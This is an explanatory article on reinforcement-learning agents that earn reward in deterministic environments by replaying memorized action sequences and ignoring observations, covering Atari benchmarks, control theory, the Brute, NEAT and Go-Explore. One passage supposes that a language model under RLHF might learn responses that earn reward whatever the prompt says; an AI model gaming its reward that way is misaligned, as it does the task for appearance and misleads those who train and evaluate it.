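# Reinforcement learners that ignore their observations in deterministic environments

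## What it means for a trained agent to ignore its observations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more reward over time. Nothing in this procedure requires the program to respond to its situation. If the same actions always lead to the same result, the program can earn a high reward by repeating a fixed sequence of actions without using the images or readings it receives. Much of the evidence on this comes from Atari video games, though researchers have since asked similar questions about robots and language models.

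In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) describe two clear cases. They trained neural networks on six Atari games with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, then examined how each network used its memory and its view of the screen. The Bowling network ignored the screen. It played a fixed opening series of moves and then repeated another series in a loop. It scored 60 points, while DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of Atari games, had scored 42.4 under somewhat different test conditions. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the network pushed the joystick up at every step. This repeatedly gets the chicken across because a collision only knocks it back. The network scored 21 against DQN's 30.3, which suggests that watching the cars can raise the score but isn't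 necessary to earn points.

Koul and colleagues remark that the Bowling network's fixed routine is not obvious from watching it play. They found the routine by training a small auxiliary network to compress the features of each screen into a code whose units could only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to rebuild the features from the code. They inserted this compressor between the part of the playing network that processes the screen and the part that holds its memory, and they compressed the memory in the same way. The result is a finite-state machine, which consists of a list of memory states, each with an action attached, and a table showing which state follows which for every coded screen. In Bowling and Freeway, every screen produced the same code, so the memory part of the network received the same input whatever was on the screen. The network's score stayed the same without any retraining.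 The Bowling player was reduced to 24 to 33 memory states, depending on the size of the code, which tracked its position in the routine.

### Open-loop and closed-loop policies

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is what it acts on. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a game screen, a sensor reading or a prompt. It then chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*. An *episode* is one run from a start state to an end, such as a single game of Bowling. In Atari games, the score is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and training changes this rule.

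An *open-loop* policy is one whose actions depend only on the time step. For example, a lawn sprinkler on a timer comes on at six every morning, even in the rain. A *closed-loop* policy chooses actions based on what the agent observes, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. For an episode of T steps, an open-loop policy is a list of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{T−1}, where u_t does not depend on what happened before step t. A closed-loop policy has to supply an action for every state the agent might meet. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding the list is a much simpler problem, and proposes methods that learn such lists on purpose. Engineers use open-loop control widely, so an open-loop policy is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

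The difference matters when the same sequence of actions can lead to different outcomes. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A traveller with a fixed plan must choose left or right before setting out, and may run into the obstacle either way. A traveller who can look first and then take the open passage may do better on the short route than on a longer, safe one. If the obstacle always blocked the left passage, the traveller could plan to go right without looking.

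Some agents respond to their observations but gain nothing by it, which complicates what it means to "ignore" them. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied a similar analysis to seven deterministic Atari games. Most of the machines they extracted had branching points, where the next state depended on what was on the screen. They then deleted branches one at a time, sending the agent down the most frequent branch instead, and kept each deletion if the score held up. In all seven games they could remove every branching point this way, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that scored as well as the original.

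In Pong, one of these branching points depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which had no bearing on how to win the point. Danesh and colleagues compare such an agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a store by whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver's behavior depends on the thermometer, but the trip would go just as well without it. Their own Bowling agent also responded to observations it didn't need, so it was not strictly blind like the one Koul and colleagues had trained. A test that only measures whether behavior changes when the screen changes would count all these agents as responsive, so the test must also measure the score.

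The pruning method does not find a fixed sequence in every environment. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with random variation, it left 184 branching points in one version of the agent and 230 in another.

### Why Atari games repeat themselves exactly

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the standard platform for this research, known as ALE. It lets a program play Atari 2600 games in place of a person, and is built around Stella, an open-source emulator, which is software that reproduces the behavior of another machine. By default, each observation is a single screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent has 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with and without the fire button. The reward is typically the change in score since the last frame. An episode begins on the first frame after a reset and ends when the game does. *JAXtari*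 (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still calls ALE the primary benchmark for reinforcement learning.

Open-loop policies were part of ALE from the beginning. Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with one that repeats a single action for the whole game. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that avoids playing loses no points.

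The Atari console draws 60 frames per second, and agents rarely choose a new action for each one. Under *frame skipping*, the agent's chosen action repeats for a set number of frames, commonly four or five, before the agent chooses again. This simplifies the learning problem and speeds up the simulation. It also makes the agent briefly open-loop, because nothing that appears during the skipped frames can change the action in progress. With a choice every five frames, each open-loop period lasts a twelfth of a second. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues tested much longer gaps in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015), and their agents for the submarine game Seaquest did best when they chose an action only once every three seconds.

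Memorizing a whole game is possible because almost all emulated Atari games are deterministic, meaning the same start and the same actions always produce the same outcome. They are deterministic because the original console had no source of entropy, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), so games had nothing unpredictable from which to make random numbers.

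Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how the original programmers made deterministic games unpredictable to players. Games commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a row of bits that shifts by one place at each step and fills the gap with a combination of its earlier bits. The output looks irregular, but the starting value, or seed, determines all of it, and the programmers had to write that seed into the cartridge. They therefore advanced the register once per frame, even during the title screen. People take a variable time to start playing, and at 60 frames a second, a half-second delay advances the register by 30 steps, so the game draws different numbers. Other games used the player's moves as a source of variation. To players, the enemies in River Raid therefore seemed to move unpredictably, and the bat in Adventure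 seemed to steal and hide things at random.

A computer player doesn't supply such variation. ALE starts each episode from the same state, so the register always holds the same value when an agent begins at once. An agent that waited 30 frames might meet different enemies, but it would meet the same ones every time it waited that long. The player's moves don't guarantee randomness either, since a program can repeat them exactly.

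By default, ALE now sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one, a rule researchers call sticky actions. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the platform's documentation, describes the setting as a way to separate research on optimizing a single trajectory from research on controllers that cope with disturbance. Users can still switch it off.

### Three claims that need different evidence

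When an agent scores well in a deterministic game, a critic may claim that the environment permits an open-loop solution, that the agent has learned one, or that the agent will fail when conditions change. These claims are separate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Whether an open-loop solution exists depends only on the environment. In a deterministic game with a fixed start state, anyone can show that one exists by recording the actions of a good run and replaying them. It is harder to determine how well a fixed action sequence can perform in other settings and how readily a learning algorithm finds one. Researchers have studied these questions through theory and through experiments with agents built to memorize or to train without observations. These experiments show how much reward an agent can earn without observations, but they provide little evidence about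 what an ordinary agent does with the observations it receives.

To show that a particular agent has learned an open-loop policy, researchers have to examine that agent. Danesh and colleagues point out that an open-loop solution exists for any deterministic game, but a network need not learn it, and most of their networks learned policies with branches. Both they and Koul and colleagues examined agents by analyzing the structure of their policies. A more common method is a perturbation test, in which the researcher changes the input or the environment in a controlled way and measures how behavior and score change.

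Whether an agent fails under changed conditions depends on both the agent and the change. Researchers study this by running a trained agent on levels it has not seen, under random disturbances, or on a physical robot. Delfosse and colleagues built JAXtari, a rewritten set of Atari games, partly for this purpose. A researcher can train an agent on the normal game, then move an object, change a color or alter a rule, and see how the score changes without further training.

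Ignoring observations and breaking easily are different properties of an agent. Machado and colleagues come close to equating them when they call for a test that can tell "brittle, open-loop solutions" from "robust, closed-loop solutions". The pairing is reasonable for long and finely timed sequences, where one slip can put every later action out of place. But the Freeway agent that always pushes up is completely open-loop, and sticky actions do not affect it, because repeating its last action gives the action it was about to take anyway. Hausknecht and Stone noted this exception for any policy that only ever selects one action. An agent can also fail *because* it uses the screen. Delfosse and colleagues are concerned with agents that rely on a narrow visual cue and collapse when it changes. Such a change would not affect an agent that plays a fixed sequence of actions.

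These distinctions apply equally to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score well under a model of human preferences. During this training, the language model is an agent and the prompt is its observation, so it too might learn responses that earn reward whatever the prompt is.

The same question arises for language models that act over many steps, although "open-loop" has a somewhat different meaning there. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a system open-loop if it fixes all its steps after reading the initial request and takes in no feedback while carrying them out. One of its examples is HuggingGPT, which plans a complete sequence of tasks from the user's request. Such a system still responds to its first observation, unlike the Bowling agent, whose actions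 depended on the time step alone. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) have models that read both text and images play 20 ALE games with sticky actions switched off. They test, among other things, whether the models choose their actions from the current frame or from the text history.

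## Theory: when a fixed sequence of actions is as good as reacting

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for choosing the start state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent observes the whole state. If part of the state is hidden, as when a robot in a maze sees only the wall ahead, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP.

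The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

### Why a deterministic problem always has an optimal fixed sequence

Suppose that every episode starts in the same state s₀, and that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). The proof that some fixed sequence is optimal takes three steps:

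1. Run an optimal policy from s₀ and write down its actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1}.
2. Start again from s₀ and replay the list without looking. The first action leads to the same s₁ as before, so the second leads to the same s₂, and so on to the end.
3. The replay passes through the same states and collects the same rewards, so its return is also optimal.

If the optimal policy chooses some actions at random, its expected return is an average over many action sequences, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. Replaying that sequence doesn't require observations, so hiding the state from the agent doesn't lower the best possible return.

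In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) treats a deterministic problem with finitely many states as a search for the shortest path through a graph. In one example, a machine must perform operations A, B, C and D, with A before B and C before D. Starting with A costs 5, starting with C costs 3, and each change of operation has its own setup cost. Six orders satisfy these rules, with total costs from 10 to 17, and the cheapest is C, A, B, D. An operator could follow this order without checking anything along the way.

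Bertsekas finds the order by *dynamic programming*, which works backward from the end and calculates the cheapest way to finish from every partial schedule. The result therefore covers situations that the card doesn't. For example, if the machine has done A and then C, finishing with B then D costs 5, while D then B costs 9. Someone following the card never needs to know this, because the cheapest order starts with C.

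The proof also works for teams. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks in which several agents act at once, each with its own partial view. If the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, some optimal joint policy needs only the time step and the agent's identity. Each agent has its own list of actions, and a shared policy uses the agent's identity to select the list. The agents don't need to observe each other because their lists are already coordinated.

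Ellis and colleagues distinguish ordinary partial observability from a *meaningful* kind, in which one agent sees something that matters for another agent's actions but that the other agent cannot see or infer. They argue that a task without randomness cannot have the meaningful kind, and use this reasoning to examine a popular StarCraft benchmark.

Replaying actions can also help an algorithm learn a policy that does respond to the state. To compare two actions in the same state, an algorithm has to reach that state at least twice. For random environments, the method that Mou, Wen and Chen (2020) propose in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* needs a simulator that can start from any state, and it averages over many runs. In a deterministic environment, their algorithm returns to a state by repeating the actions that led there, and it needs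 neither the simulator nor the averaging.

### The value of feedback

An example in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, shows how randomness changes the result. An agent chooses up or down twice. If it first goes down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it first goes up, it lands in one of two states with equal probability. In one state, going up earns 30 and going down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed.

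| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Up, then up | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 |
| Up, then down | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Down, then up | 20 |
| Down, then down | 20 |
| Up, then look and choose | 30 |

The best fixed plan earns 20, but an agent that uses its observation after the first step can always earn 30. The *value of feedback* is the difference between the best closed-loop return and the best open-loop return, which here is 10. It can't be negative, because a closed-loop policy can ignore its observations. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start state, the value of feedback is zero.

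Even in a random environment, feedback has value only when something the agent might see would change its best action. If going up earned 30 in both of the uncertain states, the agent could go up twice without looking and lose nothing. If only the start state is random, an agent that can see the whole state can look once at the start, choose the best sequence of actions for that state, and follow it without looking again.

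*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) shows, under fairly weak assumptions, that the mutual information between the actions and the states sets an upper limit on the gain from closed-loop control. This limit never decreases as the mutual information grows. In Murphy's example, the agent earns 30 by matching its second action to the result of a coin flip, which requires one bit of information.

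Observing later states doesn't help if the agent doesn't account for those observations when it plans. *Model predictive control* is a common method that finds the best fixed sequence, carries out its first action, observes the new state and plans again. In Murphy's example, an agent using this method would choose down, because the best fixed sequences start that way. After that move, it can no longer earn 30, whatever it observes. Replanning works better when outcomes are predictable, and Murphy notes that the method is popular for deterministic problems with continuous actions.

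### Why reward cannot tell the policies apart

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a policy takes only one path. Any other policy that chooses the same actions along that path gets the same return, whatever it would do elsewhere. In the scheduling problem, for example, a policy that would finish badly after A and C still achieves the lowest cost of 10, as long as it starts with C and follows the card.

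A closed-loop policy that could recover from any disturbance and a memorized list of actions can therefore have identical training scores, so behavior off the path depends on the form of the policy and the learning algorithm. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, training doesn't change the entries for unvisited states. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so what it learns on the path can also improve or worsen its behavior elsewhere. It may rely on a cue that is informative only along its usual path, a problem called *policy confounding*.

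*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for systems whose state x is a list of D numbers. The next state is Ax + Bu, where u is the action and the matrices A and B describe the system. The policy is a matrix K, which sets u = Kx. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states, so the ideal policy brings the state to zero in one step. From a start state x₀, this requires Kx₀ = −B⁻¹Ax₀.

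If the training starts do not span all D dimensions, infinitely many matrices K meet this condition. They all have the lowest possible training cost, and they all give the same first action as each other from any given training start. From a start orthogonal to all the training starts, their actions can differ arbitrarily.

Razin and colleagues proved that which of these policies the learner ends up with depends on the states the system visits during training. Their learning algorithm starts with K = 0 and repeatedly adjusts K to reduce the cost. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, each action is added to the state, and the state stays the same without an action. If every training run starts at (1, 0), the second number stays at 0 throughout training. Training then never changes the policy's response to the second number, so the trained policy does nothing from (0, 1).

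If the system instead swaps the two numbers at each step, the early runs also pass through (0, 1). If the runs last at least two steps, training starts to correct the policy's response there too. Success from (1, 0) is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Razin and colleagues found that a policy trained from a few starting states does not extrapolate at all to new ones when the training runs explore too little. They also constructed a case in which it extrapolates perfectly. For randomly generated systems, they proved that some extrapolation occurs on average, and that it is very likely when the state has many dimensions. They saw similar effects in experiments on nonlinear systems with neural-network policies.

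These results show that memorization is possible, not that a particular agent has learned it.

### Training on a few environments hides which one the agent is in

Designers often train an agent on many levels or settings so that one list of actions can't solve them all. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that training can still favor a strategy that isn't the best one for new levels, even when the agent sees the whole state and the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. In their example, a robot feeds the otters in different zoos. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that always shows where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and peeking is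 better if that happens more than 5% of the time.

The new map shows where the otters are, but the robot hasn't learned enough to read it reliably, so their location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a POMDP whose hidden part is the identity of the environment. At the start of each episode, an environment is drawn at random from those that fit the training data, in proportion to how probable each one is. The agent must act without knowing which one it got. They call this an *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If the assumed probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

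Two deterministic environments show how badly ordinary training can go wrong. In both, the agent can stay, which earns 0, or switch. Switching earns 1 in environment A and loses c in environment B. The agent is in B with probability ε, so each switch earns 1 − (c + 1)ε on average, which is negative if c is greater than 1/ε − 1.

For example, let ε be 0.01 and c be 199. Switching is the best action in A, which the agent faces 99% of the time, but each switch loses 1 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the episode, always switching has an expected return of −10, which is worse than choosing at random between the two actions (−5) or always staying (0).

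An agent that remembers its rewards can do much better by switching once, then continuing to switch if it earned 1 and staying if it lost 199. The first step loses 1 on average, and the later steps add 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, for an expected total of 7.91. No fixed sequence can beat 0, because every switch has a negative expected reward. Feedback therefore raises the best expected total by 7.91, even though neither environment is random. The agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in has the same effect as a random event at the start of the episode.

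In a variation with three actions, the two environments are equally likely. One kind of switch earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, the other does the reverse, and staying still earns 0 in both. An agent without memory should always stay. Staying is not the best action in either environment, so learning the best policy for each and then choosing between them would never lead to this answer.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing one point for each wrong answer. They trained it with DQN on 10,000 pictures. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer at every later step. Versions that guessed at random after the first mistake, or went through the remaining labels in order of likelihood, did equally well in training and better on new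 pictures. The DQN agent didn't respond to its own mistakes, so its sequence of actions was fixed once it had seen the picture.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that general remedies that make the agent's actions more random during training can also fail badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent doesn't know. The agent may do best to act predictably in a maze like those from its training, but may need to explore an unfamiliar one.

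"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" introduces LEEP, a method that trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them and combines them into one. LEEP was tested on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels by computer. With 200 training levels, it scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained, random policy. The four games were chosen because earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores in them, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

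### When open-loop control is a sensible choice

*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* points out that open-loop controllers are cheaper because they don't need sensors. They can also act at a higher frequency, because they don't have to wait for measurements or process them.

The methods in *A Pontryagin Perspective* use observations to learn a sequence of actions that can then run without observations. The algorithm runs its current sequence on the real system and records the states. It then works backward from the end, estimating how a small change in each state would affect later rewards, and adjusts every action accordingly. One version estimates these effects with an approximate model of the system. It can tolerate some errors in the model because the states come from real runs, so prediction errors do not build up along the path.

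The resulting sequences can swing a hanging pendulum upright without any feedback. The method also performed about as well as soft actor-critic, a widely used closed-loop algorithm, on two simulated walking robots over episodes of 100 steps. The robots' start states varied at random, and only soft actor-critic could adapt to them.

This works because small errors do not always grow. In another of Bertsekas's examples, material passes through a series of ovens, and its temperature after each one is (1 − a) times its previous temperature plus a times the heat applied, where a is between 0 and 1. If the material starts 20 degrees warmer than planned and the heat settings stay the same, each oven multiplies the error by 1 − a. With a = 0.5, the error is only 1.25 degrees after four ovens, so the fixed plan is still good enough.

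How well a fixed sequence of actions works depends on how large the disturbances are and whether the system makes them shrink or grow. In an unstable system, even small errors grow. A pendulum balanced upright falls if it leans even slightly, so a fixed sequence normally cannot keep it there, although rapid vibration can stabilize some such systems. *A Pontryagin Perspective* also rules out open-loop control for following a set path under noisy conditions and for games such as Go, where a player must respond to an opponent.

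Engineers can also combine a fixed sequence with a simple correction. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes planning the best sequence as if there were no noise, then adding to each action a correction proportional to how far the state has drifted from the plan. If the drift becomes large, the controller makes a new plan. For small noise of size ε, the performance of this approach differs from the best possible by an amount of order ε⁴, so halving the noise would reduce the difference about sixteenfold.

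## Agents that won Atari games by replaying memorized actions

A deterministic game with a fixed start always has an optimal sequence of actions, but that sequence can be hard to find. An Atari agent that chooses among 18 actions every five frames can make its first ten choices in about 3.6 trillion ways, and those choices cover less than a second of play. Researchers have nevertheless built agents that search for good sequences and replay them, and some outscored the learning algorithms of their day.

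### How the Brute works

The simplest of these agents is the Brute, which Machado and colleagues describe as an algorithm designed to exploit ALE's determinism. It also relies on the observation that the general direction of play in Atari games usually matters more than any single action, so a search that follows a few promising lines of play can do well.

The Brute stores its experience as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a *history*, the complete list of actions and screens up to that point. Because the game is deterministic, the actions alone identify a node, so the observations the Brute receives don't help it choose.

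For the same reason, trying an action once from a node gives its exact result. The Brute repeats three steps:

1. It plays a game, usually choosing the action with the highest known value at each node and occasionally choosing at random.
2. It adds any new histories to the tree, along with their rewards.
3. It works backward from the end of the game to the root, updating the value of each action it took.

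The value of action a after history h is q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b), where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the history that follows, and the maximum is over the next actions b. An untried action has a value of minus infinity, so it never ranks above one the Brute has tried. This is dynamic programming on the part of the game that the Brute has seen. The Brute has already found a way to earn each finite value, so the values can't be too high, though they may be too low if it hasn't discovered a better continuation.

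In the experiments, the Brute took a random action with probability 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to the node. This is about 0.7% at a new node and 0.06% after 2,800 visits, so the Brute explores less in the opening, which it has replayed many times. If a random action takes it to a new history, all the actions there are untried and have the same value, so it chooses among them at random and continues to play randomly until the game ends.

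A game of three moves, each left (L) or right (R), shows how the values change:

| Game | Moves | Rewards | Total | Value of opening L | Value of opening R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, R, L | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | untried |
| 2 | L, L, R | 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | untried |
| 3 | R, L, L | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | L, L, R | 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The Brute plays the first game at random, then values its moves from last to first. The last move is worth 0, the R before it is worth 1 + 0 = 1, and the opening L is worth 0 + 1 = 1. In the second game, it opens with L again, deviates on the second move and happens to earn 5 at the end. The node after the opening L now has two known continuations, worth 5 and 1, so the opening L is now worth 5. In the third game, it deviates on the first move and earns only 2. In the fourth game, it replays its best sequence without deviating.

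Suppose R, R, R would have earned 2, 0 and 8, for a total of 10. To discover this, the Brute has to deviate on the first move, deviate again on the second and then happen to pick R on the third. The chance of this in the fifth game is about one in 600,000. A full-length Atari game has thousands of choices, so the Brute often deviates somewhere, but it rarely makes two particular deviations in the same game.

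### Where the Brute won and lost

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), on five games. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. Sarsa(λ) estimates future reward as a weighted sum of features, called Blob-PROST, that record how patches of color are positioned relative to each other on the screen and over time. Each agent played 50 million frames, nearly ten days at normal speed, without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training, so the Brute's averages include games in which it deviated from its best sequence.

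| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. The scores are averages over 24 training runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and five for DQN, and the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. Both games are among five that the creators of ALE had proposed years earlier for tuning algorithms, so Machado and colleagues did not pick them to suit the Brute.

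The Brute did better in an earlier comparison. Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 report by Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling in which it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That report used a different evaluation protocol, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

The Brute did worst in Freeway, where the player earns a point each time the chicken crosses the road and nothing for getting partway. Random exploration fails there, according to *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014), because a random player is unlikely to press up often enough to get across, and collisions make it harder. The paper's random player averaged 0 points over 30 games.

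The Brute depends on random play to find each new reward. Once it has crossed the road by chance, it can replay the actions that worked. But the second crossing starts from a new history, and the tree contains nothing about what to do there, so the Brute has to find its way across by chance again.

Yet an agent can score in Freeway without seeing the cars, as the network that always pushed up showed. Hausknecht and colleagues also trained networks on grids of random numbers in place of the screen, with the same series of grids in every game. One type of network averaged 30 points in Freeway this way, close to the 30.8 it averaged when given the positions of the objects on the screen. Good fixed sequences of actions therefore exist for Freeway, but the Brute's search fails to find them.

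The same weakness probably lowered the Brute's scores in Beam Rider and Seaquest. If DQN learns to shoot one enemy, its network can respond the same way to a similar enemy later, while the Brute has to find each successful shot separately.

### Networks evolved on a game that never changes

A neural network can also memorize a deterministic game without a tree or a list of actions. Hausknecht and colleagues trained their networks by *neuroevolution*, which keeps a population of networks and breeds new ones from those that score best. Their most successful method was NEAT (Neuro-Evolution of Augmenting Topologies). It starts with simple networks and combines and mutates them, changing connection strengths and sometimes adding connections or units. It also protects unusual networks from immediate competition with the rest, so new structures have time to improve.

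For each Atari game, Hausknecht and colleagues evolved a population of 100 networks for 150 generations, or 15,000 episodes in all. A network's fitness was its score in a single episode of up to 50,000 frames, about 14 minutes. One episode would be a noisy measure in a random environment, because a poor network might get lucky. But if a network scores well through a coincidence of timing in a deterministic game, it will get the same score the next time, so selection has no basis for discarding it.

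Hausknecht and Stone later took one of these agents, which had evolved entirely on deterministic games, and named it *memorizing-NEAT*. They compared it with *randomized-NEAT*, which had evolved on the same games but with a 0.005 probability at each step that a random action would replace the chosen one. For an agent that acts on every frame, this means a random action about every three seconds, or about 250 in a game of maximum length. These random actions would repeatedly disrupt a lineage that depended on one exact sequence.

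Randomized-NEAT scored lower than memorizing-NEAT in the deterministic games but tolerated randomness better. Even small amounts of randomness sharply reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores. The random actions may have lowered randomized-NEAT's scores both by ruling out strategies that need perfect timing and by making a single game a less reliable guide to which networks to keep.

Hausknecht and Stone do not specify what input memorizing-NEAT received, so the agent may not have been blind, despite its name. The networks in the earlier study had no internal memory, so they couldn't count steps, and the same input always produced the same action. Such a network can memorize a game only by associating actions with the particular inputs it receives along its usual path. These inputs may be the meaningless grids of numbers, which in effect serve as a clock, or real screens. With real screens, the policy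 is closed-loop in form, but it is still effectively a recording if its responses work only on that path.

Machado and colleagues also cite a study of frame skipping by Braylan and colleagues as evidence that agents can exploit determinism by memorizing actions. This evidence is weaker because the study did not test for memorization, and its evolved networks received the positions of objects on the screen. In Seaquest, the networks did best when they chose an action once every three seconds. At that rate, a 50,000-frame game has fewer than 300 choices, so a memorized sequence would be fairly short. The study also reported the highest score that any network reached in a single game, which favors lucky sequences. But networks that choose well at long intervals without memorizing would produce the same results.

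### Go-Explore: memorize first, then learn to react

In some games, rewards are so far apart that neither random play nor ordinary reinforcement learning finds many of them. The best-known example is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms and collects keys to open doors. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that ordinary algorithms usually fail to get out of the first room.

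Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, give two reasons why algorithms explore badly. An algorithm may lose track of a promising place it reached earlier, or it may fail to return there because it keeps taking random actions along the way. The Brute has the second problem, since a random action early in a long sequence prevents it from reaching the end.

Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best sequence of actions for reaching each one. It then repeats the following steps:

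1. It selects a place from the archive at random, favoring the more promising ones.
2. It returns there without taking any random actions.
3. It explores from there by taking random actions, usually 100 of them, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action each time.
4. It adds any new places to the archive. If it has found a better route to a known place, such as one with a higher score, it replaces the old route.

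Go-Explore identifies new places by shrinking each screen to a coarse gray image and treating all screens with the same image as one place. In the 2018 version, the image was 11 pixels by 8, with eight shades of gray. Observations therefore guide the search, but the resulting list of actions can be replayed without them. The search phase uses no neural network.

The lists of memorized actions scored higher than human players in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried, and higher than the best published learning algorithms in 46 of them. The comparison with those algorithms favors the lists, which ran in deterministic games, while the published results came from games with sticky actions. Even so, the results show that memorized sequences can score highly across the whole benchmark.

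Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the lists also fail in even slightly different states, such as those that result from waiting a moment before starting to play. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to play from the screen, using the lists as demonstrations. The training method, called the backward algorithm, starts the network near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point earlier as the network learns to match the demonstrated score. Ecoffet and colleagues turned on sticky actions during this phase, so a network that only reproduced the list would end up taking actions at the wrong times.

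On Montezuma's Revenge, the first phase found action sequences that scored 24,758 on average, and the trained networks averaged 43,791. The best earlier algorithm had scored 11,618, and the average human 4,753. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the networks with sticky actions. They ran copies saved at different stages of training for 100 games each, then ran the best copy for 1,000 new games so that lucky scores in the first test would not inflate the result.

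They repeated this for ten other games that were hard to explore or where earlier algorithms scored below humans. The networks beat their demonstrations in six games, partly because each network could learn from the best of ten demonstrations. They scored lower in three, including Gravitar, where the demonstrations averaged 13,385 and the networks 7,588. A good memorized sequence is therefore a useful starting point for training a policy that reacts, but the policy may score lower than the sequence.

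Go-Explore did far better with some knowledge of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote small programs to read the player's position, room, level and keys from the screen, and defined places by these values instead of by the coarse images. The resulting networks averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million.

### Does Go-Explore depend on a resettable simulator?

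Go-Explore's first phase returned to each place by loading a saved state of the game, which a robot in the physical world cannot do. Loading saved states also affects how Go-Explore's scores compare with those of algorithms that had learned Montezuma's Revenge without it, some of them with randomness throughout training.

Lehman and colleagues replied that loading a saved state only makes the search faster. Go-Explore can also return to a place by replaying the actions that led there, although solving the first level of Montezuma's Revenge would then take 45 times as long. Replaying requires a deterministic environment, so this answers only part of the objection. For random environments, they proposed training a policy to travel to a chosen place and respond to disturbances on the way.

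They also argued that the objection often matters little in practice. Most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, which engineers can usually make deterministic and resettable. If the final policy copes with randomness, it doesn't matter that earlier training relied on determinism. They accepted that this doesn't help an agent that has to learn directly in the physical world, and suggested separate benchmarks for the two cases. At the time, they had tested Go-Explore only on the kind of benchmark that introduces randomness at test time.

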